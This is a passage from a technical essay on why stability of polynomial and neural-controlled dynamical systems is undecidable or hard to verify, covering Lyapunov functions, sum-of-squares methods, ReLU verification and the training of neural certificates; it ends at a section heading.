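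The theorems guarantee a smooth function, but it need not have a formula in polynomials, exponentials or anything else a person would write down. Liu and Fitzsimmons (2026), in *A Globally Asymptotically Stable Planar Homogeneous Polynomial Vector Field*, point out that a stronger theorem would make stability decidable for polynomial systems. Suppose every stable polynomial system had a polynomial $V$ whose degree stayed below a bound that one could compute from the system's coefficients. The statement "there exist coefficients for which $V$ meets the Lyapunov conditions near the equilibrium" combines polynomial inequalities over the real numbers with "and", "or", "not", "for all" and "there exists". Alfred Tarski's algorithm decides any statement of this form, so one run would settle whether the system is stable. Therefore, if stability is undecidable for a class of polynomial systems, no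 such bound exists for that class.

### A one-layer network fed back on itself

A problem is *undecidable* if no algorithm gives the right answer to every instance in finite time. The classic example is Alan Turing's halting problem, which asks whether a given program ever stops. To prove that another problem is undecidable, one shows how to translate any program into an instance of it, so that an algorithm for the new problem would also solve the halting problem or one just as hard.

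Blondel, Bournez, Koiran and Tsitsiklis did this in 2001, in *The stability of saturated linear dynamical systems is undecidable*. Their systems move in discrete steps:

$$x(t+1) = \text{sat}(Ax(t))$$

The matrix $A$ has rational entries, and sat clips each component to the range from −1 to 1, as it clipped the cart's motor force. The system is a one-layer neural network whose output becomes its next input. No algorithm can decide for every $A$ whether this system is *globally* asymptotically stable, meaning that the region of attraction is the whole state space. Without the clipping, stability can be determined from the eigenvalues of $A$.

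The underlying idea is that such a system can act as a computer. A standard encoding illustrates how. Let $\sigma$ clip numbers to the range from 0 to 1. A single number $q$ can store a stack of bits as base-4 digits, with 1 standing for a zero and 3 for a one. Then $q$ is at least 3/4 if the top bit is a one and at most 1/2 if it is a zero, so $\sigma(4q - 2)$ is exactly the top bit. Putting a zero on top changes $q$ to $q/4 + 1/4$, putting a one on top changes it to $q/4 + 3/4$, and removing the top bit $b$ gives $4q - (2b+1)$. Two such stacks can hold the two halves of a Turing machine's tape, and further clipped sums can select the next operation.

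However, global stability concerns every starting state, so the proof must do more than simulate a program along one trajectory. It must also control what happens from every other state, including those that encode no sensible memory contents.

Löfberg (2026), in *The Global Asymptotic Stability Problem for Linear MPC Is Undecidable*, restates the theorem and adds several variants. The problem is already undecidable for continuous piecewise-linear maps in three dimensions. It is also undecidable when a ReLU network controls a linear system, which Löfberg credits to Milan Korda. This is easy to see for the system $x(t+1) = u(t)$, because a ReLU network can compute the controller $u = \text{sat}(Ax)$ exactly, with two hidden units per component, as for the cart.

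Neural networks are not essential to the difficulty, though. Löfberg's own results concern model predictive control, a standard industrial method that solves a small optimisation problem at every step. He takes the system $x(t+1) = 2Ax(t) + u(t)$ and a controller that looks one step ahead. It minimises $\|u\|^2 + \|z\|^2$, where $z$ is the next state, subject to each component of $z$ lying between −1 and 1. Since $u = z - 2Ax$, the cost is

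$$\|z - 2Ax\|^2 + \|z\|^2 = 2\|z - Ax\|^2 + 2\|Ax\|^2$$

The best $z$ is therefore the point of the box closest to $Ax$, which is $\text{sat}(Ax)$. This standard type of controller thus reproduces the undecidable system exactly. Deciding stability only on the box, which is bounded, is just as hard, because every trajectory enters the box after one step and stays there.

### Cubic systems and a logic puzzle

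In continuous time, much of the work concerns polynomial dynamics. Such dynamics are *homogeneous* of degree three, or cubic, if every term has total degree three, as $x^2y$ does. Local and global asymptotic stability are then equivalent, because scaling a trajectory up or down gives another trajectory at a different speed.

Amir Ali Ahmadi proved in 2012 that deciding asymptotic stability is strongly NP-hard for cubic homogeneous systems. An *NP-hard* problem is at least as hard as every problem whose "yes" answers have short evidence that can be checked quickly. No known method for solving NP-hard problems avoids exponential time in the worst case. A *strongly* NP-hard problem stays NP-hard even when all the coefficients are small.

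The proof encodes a logic puzzle in a polynomial. The puzzle has true-or-false variables and a list of clauses, each containing three literals (a variable or its negation). The task is to make exactly one literal true in every clause. Write true as 1 and false as −1, and let

$$p(x, y) = \sum_i (y^2 - x_i^2)^2 + y^2\sum_{\text{clauses}} (\ell_1 + \ell_2 + \ell_3 + y)^2$$

where each literal $\ell$ is some $x_i$ or $-x_i$. At $y = 1$, the first sum is zero only if every $x_i$ is 1 or −1, and the second only if the literals in each clause add up to −1, which means that exactly one of them is true. So $p$ is never negative, and it reaches zero away from the origin exactly when the puzzle has a solution. Now let the state $z = (x, y)$ move downhill on $p$:

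$$\dot{z} = -\nabla p(z)$$

These dynamics are cubic and homogeneous. If the puzzle has no solution, $p$ is a Lyapunov function, with $\dot{p} = -\|\nabla p\|^2$. If it has a solution, $p$ equals its minimum, zero, everywhere on some line through the origin. A system that starts on this line never moves, so the origin is not asymptotically stable.

This construction gives the formula for the Lyapunov function from the start, and the decrease condition takes one line to prove. The hard part is deciding whether $p$ is positive, so the difficulty is in checking a candidate rather than finding one.

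### When the formula lies outside the family

Many practical methods look for $V$ in a fixed family of functions, often polynomials up to some degree. They can fail on a stable system because the family is too small. Ahmadi, Krstic and Parrilo gave a simple example with two variables:

$$\dot{x} = -x + xy, \qquad \dot{y} = -y$$

Starting from $x = 1$ and $y = k$, these equations have the solution $y = ke^{-t}$ and $x = \exp(-t + k(1 - e^{-t}))$. Both variables eventually go to zero, but $x$ grows while $y$ is above 1. Starting at $(1, 10)$, $x$ reaches $e^9/10 \approx 810$ before it starts to fall.

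No polynomial can keep decreasing through such an excursion. From $(1, k)$, the system reaches $y = 1$ with $x = e^{k-1}/k$. A Lyapunov function would need a smaller value there than at the start. As $k$ grows, a polynomial's value at $(1, k)$ grows no faster than some power of $k$, while its value at $(e^{k-1}/k,\, 1)$ grows exponentially. (If the polynomial happens not to depend on $x$ at $y = 1$, the same argument works at a nearby value of $y$.)

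A logarithm removes the problem, because it turns exponential growth into linear growth. With $V = \ln(1 + x^2) + y^2$,

$$\dot{V} = -\frac{x^2 + 2y^2 + x^2y^2 + (x - xy)^2}{1 + x^2}$$

which is negative everywhere except at the equilibrium. Between $(1, 10)$ and the peak of $x$, $V$ falls from about 100.7 to 14.4. The proof takes two lines, yet a search through polynomials of every degree would never find it. Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperlyve*, use the same system to motivate neural Lyapunov functions. It does give a reason to look beyond polynomials, but in this case the alternative can still be a short formula.

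The example depends on excursions that grow without limit. On any bounded region, a polynomial that matches $V$ and its first two derivatives closely enough would also work. One might therefore hope that polynomials suffice near an equilibrium, and for homogeneous systems Ahmadi had conjectured that they always suffice. Liu and Fitzsimmons disproved this conjecture in July 2026. In polar coordinates, their system is

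$$\dot{r} = r^3(-1 + 5\cos 2\theta), \qquad \dot{\theta} = r^2$$

which is cubic with integer coefficients when written in $x$ and $y$. The state circles the equilibrium, moving outward in some directions and inward in others. Over each half turn, its distance grows about 34-fold and shrinks nearly 800-fold, for a net reduction by a factor of 23.

A Lyapunov function has to fall even while the distance grows, so it must vary steeply with the angle. Liu and Fitzsimmons show that polynomials of any degree are too smooth for this. Suppose that $P$ is a homogeneous polynomial Lyapunov function of degree $2N$, and let $p(\theta)$ be its value on the unit circle. The decrease condition requires the function

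$$w = 1 - 5\cos 2\theta - g, \qquad g = \frac{p'}{2N\,p}$$

to be non-negative. Consider the Fourier coefficient that measures how strongly a function oscillates twice per turn. For $5\cos 2\theta$ it is 5/2. Since $w$ is non-negative and has average 1, its coefficient is at most 1. Factorising $p$ shows that the coefficient of $g$ is below 1, whatever the degree. But $w$ and $g$ together have to account for the whole 5/2, which is impossible.

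The same argument excludes every function with a convergent power series at the equilibrium, even if it only has to work in a tiny neighbourhood. Once again a short formula exists outside the family. The function $V = r^2e^{-5\sin 2\theta}$ has $\dot{V} = -2r^2V$. Liu and Fitzsimmons also give one that is a ratio of polynomials:

$$V = (x^2 + y^2)\left(\frac{x^2 - xy + y^2}{x^2 + xy + y^2}\right)^5$$

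### Certificates with no bound on their size

Ahmadi and El Khadir proved that every asymptotically stable homogeneous polynomial system has a Lyapunov function that is a ratio of polynomials. One can therefore search for a proof of stability by fixing a degree, using Tarski's algorithm to check whether a suitable ratio of that degree exists, and raising the degree until one does. This search eventually succeeds if the system is stable but runs forever if it is unstable, and one cannot tell which case applies while it is still running.

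Shevchenko, Liu and Liu (2026), in *Global asymptotic stability of homogeneous polynomial vector fields is undecidable*, prove that for each odd degree from three upwards, no algorithm can decide whether such a system is stable once the number of variables is large enough. It follows that no computable function of the coefficients bounds the size of the stability certificate, so a search for one cannot use such a bound to decide when to stop. Stability is decidable for degree one, and homogeneous systems of even degree are never asymptotically stable, so three is the lowest degree at which the problem is undecidable.

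Vladimir Arnold asked in 1976 whether an algorithm can decide the stability of polynomial systems, and later conjectured that none can. Korda (2026), in *Lyapunov stability of polynomial vector fields is undecidable*, proved this for the weaker property that trajectories starting near the equilibrium stay near it. To handle all starting states at once, he uses a simple computer that runs a program with a limit of one step, then restarts it each time the limit is reached, raising the limit by one. If the program halts after $T$ steps, at most about $T$ restarts occur, whatever the computer's initial memory contains; otherwise the restarts go on forever. Korda then constructs polynomial dynamics that simulate this computer and move the state away from the equilibrium at each restart. As a result, no trajectory grows by more than a fixed factor if the program halts, but some grow without limit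 if it never does.

For asymptotic stability, Shevchenko and colleagues use the long-run average of the rate at which the distance grows or shrinks. A homogeneous system is asymptotically stable exactly when every such average is negative. In Liu and Fitzsimmons's example the average is −1, because the $5\cos 2\theta$ term cancels out over each turn. For any program, the proof constructs an equation in whole numbers that has a solution exactly when the program halts, and then uses it to construct a system whose averages are all negative exactly when the program halts.

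To reduce the degree to three, they introduce new variables for products of the old ones, which greatly increases the dimension. For example, a system of degree 21 in five variables becomes a cubic system in 1,001 variables. They do not compute the number of variables the final theorem needs, but describe it as very large. Korda's result needs only five variables, though at a high degree. For cubic systems, even the case of three variables is open. Both papers are recent preprints, but they include formal proofs of their main theorems in Lean, a program that checks proofs step by step. Shevchenko and colleagues say that an AI model, GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, generated their original results.

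Better AI cannot remove this limit. Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁*, prove a general version for any setup in which one program proposes candidates and another checks them. If the question is undecidable and the search has a computable budget, the search fails to find an answer for infinitely many instances that have one. A better proposer finds more certificates within the budget, but a failed search still doesn't show that the system is unstable.

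### What follows for a particular controller

These theorems all concern whole classes of systems, and undecidability means that no single algorithm gives the right answer for every system in the class. For any one system, either a program that always prints "stable" or one that always prints "unstable" gives the right answer. A subclass can be much easier than the whole class; for example, one argument covers every grid with increasing controllers.

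Undecidability is compatible with every stable system having a proof. Every stable homogeneous system has a Lyapunov function that is a ratio of polynomials, and the saturated systems of Blondel and colleagues always have a proof when they are stable. If such a saturated system is asymptotically stable, no clipping occurs in some small neighbourhood of zero, and a quadratic Lyapunov function applies there. Every state in the box eventually reaches this neighbourhood, and because the box is closed and bounded, some single number of steps $T$ is enough for all of them. A computer can check exactly whether a given $T$ is enough. But no computable function of $A$ bounds $T$, so some stable systems have only extremely long proofs.

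The Ahmadi–Krstic–Parrilo example concerns only global stability, but Shevchenko and colleagues prove that local asymptotic stability is undecidable for polynomial systems in general. A better reason for caution than the global scope of the first example is that the hard cases are artificial. Mathematicians construct them to run programs or encode puzzles, and they may have little in common with a controller trained to damp oscillations.

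The theorems therefore support Ammann's first premise only in part. They rule out a universal method that finds a Lyapunov function of predictable size for every stable system. But they give no reason to think that a particular neural controller on a particular grid has no short stability proof, and the examples above show how easy it is to miss a short proof by searching the wrong family of functions.

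### Bounded regions and a tolerance

Engineers can also reply that they do not need an exact answer. The undecidable questions depend on infinite precision. In the stack encoding, a single number holds unlimited bits, but an uncertainty of one millionth leaves only about the first ten readable. No physical measurement of voltage or frequency could be precise enough to read the rest.

Gao, Avigad and Clarke turned this into a theorem about *delta-decidability*, which Gao, Kong and Clarke (2014), in *Revisiting the Complexity of Stability of Continuous and Hybrid Systems*, apply to stability. One chooses a tolerance $\delta > 0$, as small as one likes, and restricts every variable to a bounded range. The algorithm then returns one of two answers:

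- The system is stable.
- The system becomes unstable under some numerical perturbation no larger than $\delta$.

If both are true, it may return either answer. A system that is stable by a narrow margin can therefore fail the test, but the answer "stable" is always correct. The method covers almost any function engineers use, including polynomials, exponentials, sines and solutions of ordinary differential equations.

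The bounded ranges are as necessary as the tolerance. In Löfberg's example of the box, bounding the state was not enough to get an exact answer, and Gao and colleagues show that allowing a tolerance is not enough without the bounds. Their bounded version of the requirement that trajectories stay near the equilibrium also bounds time, so the answer covers trajectories only up to some time $T$.

Lyapunov functions avoid the time limit, because the decrease condition involves only states. One fixes a template for $V$ with adjustable parameters and asks whether some choice of them meets the conditions at every state in the region. The tolerance is a problem close to the equilibrium, where both $V$ and $\dot{V}$ approach zero. For the cart with the linear controller, $\dot{V}$ was $-(x_1^2 + x_2^2)$, so a tolerance of one millionth exceeds its magnitude within a distance of 0.001. One has to exclude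 a small ball around the equilibrium and prove stability there separately, for example with the Lyapunov equation for the linearised system. A negative answer shows only that no member of the template works with enough margin. A polynomial template for the Ahmadi–Krstic–Parrilo system could fail on a large region because its degree is too low.

Decidable questions can still take a long time to answer. Gao and colleagues show that the bounded question of whether a system stays near its equilibrium is in PSPACE, provided a computer can evaluate the dynamics efficiently. Problems in PSPACE need memory that grows only polynomially with the problem's size, but they may take exponential time. The search for Lyapunov parameters is in a lower class that still contains all of NP. These are upper limits on the worst case, and many large instances of NP-hard problems can be solved in practice.

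## How size and coupling defeat the standard methods

The undecidability and worst-case hardness theorems do not determine how large a neural-controlled system engineers can certify in practice. Ammann gives two reasons to expect trouble, size and entanglement, but both concern techniques for discrete programs. Those techniques typically visit a program's states one by one or follow its branches and loops. Control engineers have other methods, made for continuous systems, which size and entanglement affect differently.

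### A grid of points

The closest continuous equivalent of visiting every state is to lay a grid over the region and evaluate $\dot{V}$ at each point. The values at the points prove nothing about the gaps unless one also knows how fast $\dot{V}$ can change. Suppose that it changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, and that every state lies within a distance $r$ of some grid point. If $\dot{V} < -Lr$ at every grid point, then $\dot{V} < 0$ everywhere in the region. (Close to the equilibrium $\dot{V}$ approaches zero, so that part again needs a separate proof.)

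Even a coarse grid with 10 points per variable has $10^n$ points for $n$ variables. The swing equations for the 10-generator New England model have 20 variables, so the grid has $10^{20}$ points. Checking them all at a billion evaluations per second would take about 3,000 years.

Choosing the points more cleverly does not help much. If we know only $L$ and the values at the chosen points, $\dot{V}$ could still be positive inside a small ball that contains none of them. We would therefore need a point in every such ball, and the number of disjoint balls that fit in the region grows exponentially with $n$. To avoid this exponential growth, a method has to use the formula for $\dot{V}$ instead of treating it as a black box.

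### Sums of squares

When the dynamics are polynomial, the standard way to use the formula is *sum-of-squares programming*. It relies on the fact that a sum of squares is never negative. To prove that a polynomial $p$ of degree $2d$ is never negative, one lists all products of the variables up to degree $d$ in a vector $z$ and looks for a symmetric matrix $Q$ such that

$$p(x) = z^\top Q z$$

If $Q$ is *positive semidefinite*, meaning that $v^\top Q v \ge 0$ for every vector $v$, it factors as $Q = R^\top R$. Then $p = \|Rz\|^2$, which is a sum of squares.

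Take $p = x_1^4 - x_1^2x_2^2 + x_2^4$ and $z = (x_1^2,\; x_1x_2,\; x_2^2)$. The product $x_1^2x_2^2$ arises in two ways, as the square of the middle entry and as the product of the outer two. So $Q$ is not unique, and for any number $\lambda$ the matrix

$$Q = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & -\lambda \\ 0 & 2\lambda - 1 & 0 \\ -\lambda & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

gives back $p$. With $\lambda = 0$ there is a −1 on the diagonal, and $Q$ is not positive semidefinite. With $\lambda = 1$ it is, and we can read off $p = (x_1^2 - x_2^2)^2 + (x_1x_2)^2$.

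Matching coefficients gives linear equations for the entries of $Q$, and the positive semidefinite matrices form a convex set. The search for $Q$ is therefore a convex problem, called a *semidefinite programme*, so a solver cannot get stuck at a local optimum that is not global.

To prove stability, one leaves the coefficients of $V$ unknown too and requires both $V - \epsilon\|x\|^2$ and $-\dot{V} - \epsilon\|x\|^2$ to be sums of squares for some small $\epsilon > 0$. Since $\dot{V} = \nabla V \cdot f$ is linear in the coefficients of $V$, the problem stays convex, and the solver finds $V$ and the proof together. The Lyapunov equation for linear systems corresponds to the simplest case, $z = x$. If $V$ only has to decrease where some polynomial $g$ is non-negative, one also subtracts $\sigma g$ from the second expression, where $\sigma$ is another unknown sum of squares.

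The method can miss valid Lyapunov functions because some nonnegative polynomials are not sums of squares. A classic example is $x_1^4x_2^2 + x_1^2x_2^4 - 3x_1^2x_2^2 + 1$. The method also fails on the stable systems described earlier that have no polynomial Lyapunov function.

The side of $Q$ equals the number of products in $z$, which is $\binom{n+d}{d}$:

| Variables | Grid points | Side of $Q$, degree 4 | Side of $Q$, degree 6 |
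|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 6 | 10 |
| 10 | $10^{10}$ | 66 | 286 |
| 50 | $10^{50}$ | 1,326 | 23,426 |

The degree here is that of the polynomial in question, and $\dot{V}$ usually has a higher degree than $V$. For example, if $V$ is quartic and the dynamics are cubic, $\dot{V}$ has degree 6.

For a fixed degree, the side of $Q$ grows only as a power of $n$, far more slowly than the grid, but the computation still becomes impractical. At degree 6 with 50 variables, $Q$ has about 274 million distinct entries, and matching coefficients gives over 32 million equations. A standard interior-point solver builds a matrix with one row and one column per equation, or about $10^{15}$ entries. Even at degree 4, that matrix has about $10^{11}$ entries.

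If each variable interacts with only a few others, one can often reduce the computation by replacing the large matrix with several small ones. This works for power grids because each bus connects to only a few neighbours. But a central neural controller that takes input from every bus makes every variable interact with every other, so the matrix can no longer be split this way.

### Why neural controllers do not fit

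Matching coefficients requires $\dot{V}$ to be a polynomial. The sines in the swing equations are a small problem, because one can treat $\sin\theta$ and $\cos\theta$ as new variables $s$ and $c$ with $s^2 + c^2 = 1$. But no polynomial equation links $\tanh(z)$ to $z$, so one has to replace each tanh with upper and lower bounds, which makes the proof more conservative.

ReLUs satisfy polynomial conditions, since $y = \text{ReLU}(z)$ exactly when $y \ge 0$, $y \ge z$ and $y(y - z) = 0$. But each unit of the network then adds a variable. A system with four state variables and a controller with 256 ReLUs gives a problem with 260 variables, and at degree 4 the matrix $Q$ is 34,191 by 34,191.

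*Learning Neural Controllers for Nonlinear Systems from Data* (Hu, Liu and Wang, 2026) calls the classical sum-of-squares tools inapplicable to neural networks because the stability conditions are then non-convex. This is right for the paper's task of training the controller and $V$ together. For a network with fixed weights, the ReLU encoding makes the sum-of-squares method possible in principle, but the problem is usually too large to solve.

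### The pieces of a ReLU network

Most lines in a hand-written program involve only a few variables. In a fully connected neural network, each unit takes every output of the previous layer as input, so every network input affects every output along many paths. One measure of a ReLU network's complexity is its number of *activation regions*, the pieces of the input space on which the network is a single linear formula.

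Each ReLU in the first layer switches on or off where its input $w \cdot x + b$ crosses zero. This happens along a line when $x$ has two components, and along a hyperplane when it has more. The cart's saturated controller had two ReLUs whose lines were parallel, so they divided the plane into three regions, and only three of the four possible on-off patterns occurred. In general, $m$ lines divide a plane into at most $1 + m + m(m-1)/2$ regions. The second layer's inputs follow a different linear formula in each region, so its boundaries bend wherever they cross a first-layer line. Each further layer divides every existing region in its own way.

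Yarbrough and colleagues counted the regions of several networks within bounded sets of inputs:

| Network | Inputs | ReLUs | Regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, aircraft collision avoidance | 5 | 6 layers of 50 | 39,835 |
| Lunar lander, simulated landing | 8 | 2 layers of 64 | 734 |
| Rejoin, an aerospace control task | 8 | 2 layers of 256 | 6,370,164 |

This experiment only listed the regions and did not prove any closed loop stable. Even so, two competing tools failed to finish the Rejoin network within an hour.

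The 300 ReLUs of the ACAS Xu network have $2^{300}$ possible on-off patterns, roughly $10^{90}$, but only 39,835 occur. The lunar lander network has as many inputs as Rejoin but about 8,700 times fewer regions. The number of regions therefore depends heavily on the network and the set of inputs, and the number of variables alone is not enough to predict it.

The number of variables still matters. Yarbrough and colleagues cite a result by Hanin and Rolnick that, for random networks with $m$ units and $p$ inputs, the expected number of regions grows as $m^p/p!$. The exponent is the number of inputs, so adding state variables greatly increases the expected number of regions in a wide network.

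### Why verifying a single network is hard

Verifying a ReLU network without going through its regions probably doesn't save much work in the worst case. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) considers the problem of deciding whether any input to a network satisfies a given set of linear conditions on its inputs and outputs. The conditions can describe behavior the network should not have, so the answer shows whether that behavior ever occurs. The paper argues that this problem is *NP-complete*, meaning that it is NP-hard and that its "yes" answers have short evidence.

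The proof translates a logic puzzle called 3-SAT into a network. The puzzle again has true-or-false variables and clauses of three literals, but now each clause needs at least one true literal. Each variable becomes an input, with 1 for true and 0 for false, and the negation of $x$ is $1 - x$. For a clause with literals $q_1$, $q_2$ and $q_3$, the network computes

$$y = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - q_1 - q_2 - q_3)$$

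If one or more literals are true, the ReLU outputs 0 and $y = 1$; otherwise $y = 0$. The network then adds up $y$ for all the clauses. The sum can equal the number of clauses if and only if the puzzle has a solution. A fast method for verifying networks would therefore solve 3-SAT quickly, and with it every other problem in NP.

However, the inputs are real numbers, so they can also lie between 0 and 1, and a clause counts as satisfied if all three of its literals equal 1/3. Katz and colleagues tried to keep each input close to 0 or 1 by requiring $\text{ReLU}(\epsilon - x) + \text{ReLU}(x - 1 + \epsilon)$ to lie between 0 and $\epsilon$. But this expression is 0 at $x = 1/2$, so the requirement does not exclude that value. *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) pointed out flaws in the proof and repaired them. One condition that works is $\text{ReLU}(x - \tfrac12)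 + \text{ReLU}(\tfrac12 - x) = \tfrac12$, which holds only at 0 and 1.

They also repaired the proof that "yes" answers have short evidence. Their evidence is a list of which ReLUs are on and which are off. Once these are fixed, the remaining conditions are linear, and a computer can quickly decide whether some input satisfies them. The difficulty therefore comes from the ReLUs switching on and off. According to *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026), a network without nonlinear units gives an ordinary linear programme.

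Simplifying the network in other ways does not remove the hardness. Sälzer and Lange show that the problem stays NP-hard with one hidden layer and one output. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026) proves hardness for a version with a single input number, whose base-4 digits encode all the variables of the puzzle, much as the undecidability proofs encode a stack of bits. The problem is easier for a network with one hidden layer and a small, fixed number of inputs, because the number of regions is at most a power of the number of units and one can check them all.

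A stability proof has to show that no state violates its conditions. Deciding whether this holds is *co-NP-complete*, and a single violating state is short evidence for a "no" answer. *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks* (2024) proves co-NP-completeness for several properties that must hold for all inputs. Yarbrough and colleagues prove it for both the positivity of a ReLU Lyapunov function $V$ and its decrease condition. Their proof for the decrease condition works inside a single activation region, where $V$ is linear. The difficulty there comes from the dynamics, because deciding whether a quadratic function is ever non-negative on a polytope is already NP-complete. So even a $V$ with few regions can be hard to verify.

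Trained networks can be much easier to verify than these constructions. Splitting on every ReLU of an ACAS Xu network could produce $2^{300}$ cases, but Katz and colleagues proved several properties of such networks because their method could ignore many of the ReLUs. One property was that the network always reports no conflict if the other aircraft is far enough away. *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (Ledesma Martin and Pauli, 2026) similarly limits the number of cases by dividing the state space into boxes and introducing a zero-or-one variable only for ReLUs that might switch within a box. The ACAS Xu properties concern only the network, but a stability proof must also account for the dynamics and $V$.

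### How bounds loosen

Many verifiers try to prove $\dot{V} < 0$ on a box of states by computing an upper bound on $\dot{V}$ there. If the bound is too loose, they cannot confirm a valid $V$. The cart with the linear controller shows how this happens. Multiplying out $\nabla V \cdot f$ without simplifying gives

$$\dot{V} = 3x_1x_2 + x_2^2 - x_1^2 - x_1x_2 - 2x_1x_2 - 2x_2^2$$

Suppose $x_1$ and $x_2$ both lie between 0 and 1. The six terms then have the ranges $[0, 3]$, $[0, 1]$, $[-1, 0]$, $[-1, 0]$, $[-2, 0]$ and $[-2, 0]$. Adding them gives $[-6, 4]$. But the expression simplifies to $-x_1^2 - x_2^2$, so its true range is $[-2, 0]$. The sum could reach 4 only if $3x_1x_2$ were 3, which requires $x_1 = 1$, and $-x_1^2$ were 0, which requires $x_1 = 0$.

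Splitting the square into smaller boxes tightens the bounds. When both variables lie between 3/4 and 1, the upper bound is still 0.625. When both lie between 7/8 and 1, it is about −0.59, which proves the decrease condition on that box. Boxes nearer the equilibrium have to be even smaller, because $\dot{V}$ is closer to zero there. Covering the unit square takes 64 boxes of side 1/8. With 20 variables it would take $8^{20}$, or about $10^{18}$, so loose bounds can lead to the same exponential growth as the grid.

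For the cart, simplifying first avoids the problem. This usually isn't possible with a neural controller, because its output passes through many nonlinear units and there are no matching terms to cancel. Tools such as α,β-CROWN, the verifier that Li and colleagues describe, recover some of the cancellation by bounding each intermediate quantity with linear functions of the state instead of fixed numbers. Linear terms then cancel exactly, but each nonlinear unit still introduces an error. If a ReLU's input $z$ can lie anywhere between −1 and 1, the best linear upper bound is $(z+1)/2$, which is too high by 1/2 at $z = 0$. The errors accumulate through the controller and the dynamics, and are then multiplied by $\nabla V$, which the verifier can also only bound.

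Yarbrough and colleagues remove this last source of error by working in one activation region of $V$ at a time. In each region $\nabla V$ is constant, so they only have to bound the dynamics, including the controller. They compared this approach with α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck, the top two verifiers in a 2026 competition, by giving those tools the same valid $V$ for a robot arm over its whole domain. Neither finished within an hour, while the region-by-region method took under three minutes. Yarbrough and colleagues chose this comparison for their own tool, but since the system and $V$ were the same, the failure must lie in how the other verifiers handled them.

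### The largest certified systems

The robot arm is the largest system with a neural controller in Yarbrough and colleagues' benchmarks, though the literature may contain larger ones. It has two joints, so its state is two angles and two angular velocities. The controller has four layers of 64 tanh units. The Lyapunov function has three layers of 14 ReLUs, which produce 3,010 activation regions. The domain is the box where each state variable is within $\pi/8$ of its equilibrium value (22.5 degrees for the angles).

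As in the earlier examples, the guarantee covers only the sets $V(x) \le \rho$ that fit inside the box, although Yarbrough and colleagues describe it as certifying stability throughout the box. They also exclude states within a millionth of the equilibrium, where rounding errors make the bounds unreliable.

The other systems with neural controllers are smaller. Yarbrough and colleagues certify a pendulum with two state variables and a controller with two layers of six units. Ledesma Martin and Pauli study a pendulum and a path-tracking system in discrete time. They too leave out a neighbourhood of the equilibrium, so, as they acknowledge, their method doesn't establish asymptotic stability. By comparison, the swing equations for the New England grid, which is a small model, have 20 variables.

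Yarbrough and colleagues also certify a 10-variable model of an epidemic spreading between 10 groups. The model has quadratic dynamics and no neural controller. Its Lyapunov function has only 107 activation regions, and finding and certifying it took about a fortieth as long as for the four-variable arm. In this comparison, the arm's complicated dynamics and neural controller added far more time than the epidemic model's six extra variables.

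### Intrinsic obstacles and limits of particular methods

Verifying ReLU networks is NP-hard, so every verifier that always gives the right answer will be slow on some of them, unless all NP problems have fast algorithms, which few mathematicians expect. But like the undecidability results, this concerns only the worst cases in a class.

Exponential growth in the number of grid points is unavoidable only for methods that treat $\dot{V}$ as a black box. The huge matrices and the restriction to polynomials are specific to sum-of-squares programming, and much of the looseness in the bounds comes from bounding $V$ and the dynamics together. Researchers can reduce these problems, as the robot arm example shows. It is not known whether a general method can avoid exponential growth with the number of variables on the systems engineers care about. Some systems do allow it, since the proof for power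 grids with increasing controllers works for any number of generators.

Ammann's point about size therefore holds for methods that fill the state space with points or boxes, but a large state space does not by itself prevent a proof. Her point about entanglement is stronger, because coupling removes the sparsity that makes large sum-of-squares problems manageable, prevents the cancellations that keep bounds tight, and can make a verifier split a region many more times. The designer has some control over how hard verification is, because the same system can have many Lyapunov functions, and one with few activation regions and a wide margin in the decrease condition is much easier to verify.

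## Neural certificates: how they are trained and verified

According to Ammann's second premise, engineers can train a compact certificate for systems where nobody could write one by hand. Most attempts to do so run a loop between a *learner*, which proposes a candidate $V$, and a verifier, which looks for states where the candidate fails:

1. Sample states from the region.
2. Train $V$, and sometimes the controller too, to meet the Lyapunov conditions at those states.
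3. Pass the candidate to the verifier, which either confirms the conditions at every state or returns *counterexamples*, states that violate them.
4. Add the counterexamples to the samples and return to step 2.

Abate (2025), in *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems*, traces this scheme to *counterexample-guided inductive synthesis*, a method for writing computer programs automatically. Chang, Roohi and Gao (2019), in *Neural Lyapunov Control*, used the scheme to train a neural Lyapunov function together with a controller.

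### The loss

The learner adjusts the weights of $V$ to reduce a *loss*, a number that measures how badly $V$ violates the conditions at the sampled states $x_1, \dots, x_N$. With the equilibrium at zero, a typical loss is

$$L = \alpha_1 V(0)^2 + \frac{\alpha_2}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N \phi\big(-V(x_i)\big) + \frac{\alpha_3}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N \phi\big(\dot{V}(x_i)\big)$$

The three terms correspond to the three Lyapunov conditions, and the constants $\alpha_1$, $\alpha_2$ and $\alpha_3$ set their relative weight. In the original version, $\phi$ is the ReLU, so a state that meets the conditions adds nothing to the loss. Since $\dot{V}$ depends on the controller, the same training step can also adjust the controller's weights.

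In this version, the function $V = 0$ has zero loss but is useless as a certificate. Yarbrough and colleagues instead use $\phi(z) = \tfrac{1}{8}\ln(1 + e^{8z})$, a smoothed ReLU that stays slightly positive when $V$ only just meets a condition. A state with $\dot{V} = -0.1$ still gives $\phi = 0.046$, while one with $\dot{V} = -1$ gives almost zero. Training therefore favours a $V$ that meets the conditions with some margin.

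Designers can also build some of the conditions into the network. Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*, use

$$V(x) = |\varphi(x) - \varphi(0)| + \|(\epsilon I + R^\top R)\,x\|_1$$

where $\varphi$ is a neural network, $R$ is a trainable matrix and $\epsilon$ is a small positive number. This $V$ is zero at the equilibrium and positive everywhere else, whatever the weights, so only the decrease condition remains to be verified. Yarbrough and colleagues fix the biases of the first layer at zero, which makes all of that layer's creases pass through the equilibrium. A ReLU network needs a crease there, because a function that is linear around a point cannot have a strict minimum at it.

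### Why a perfect score on samples is not a proof

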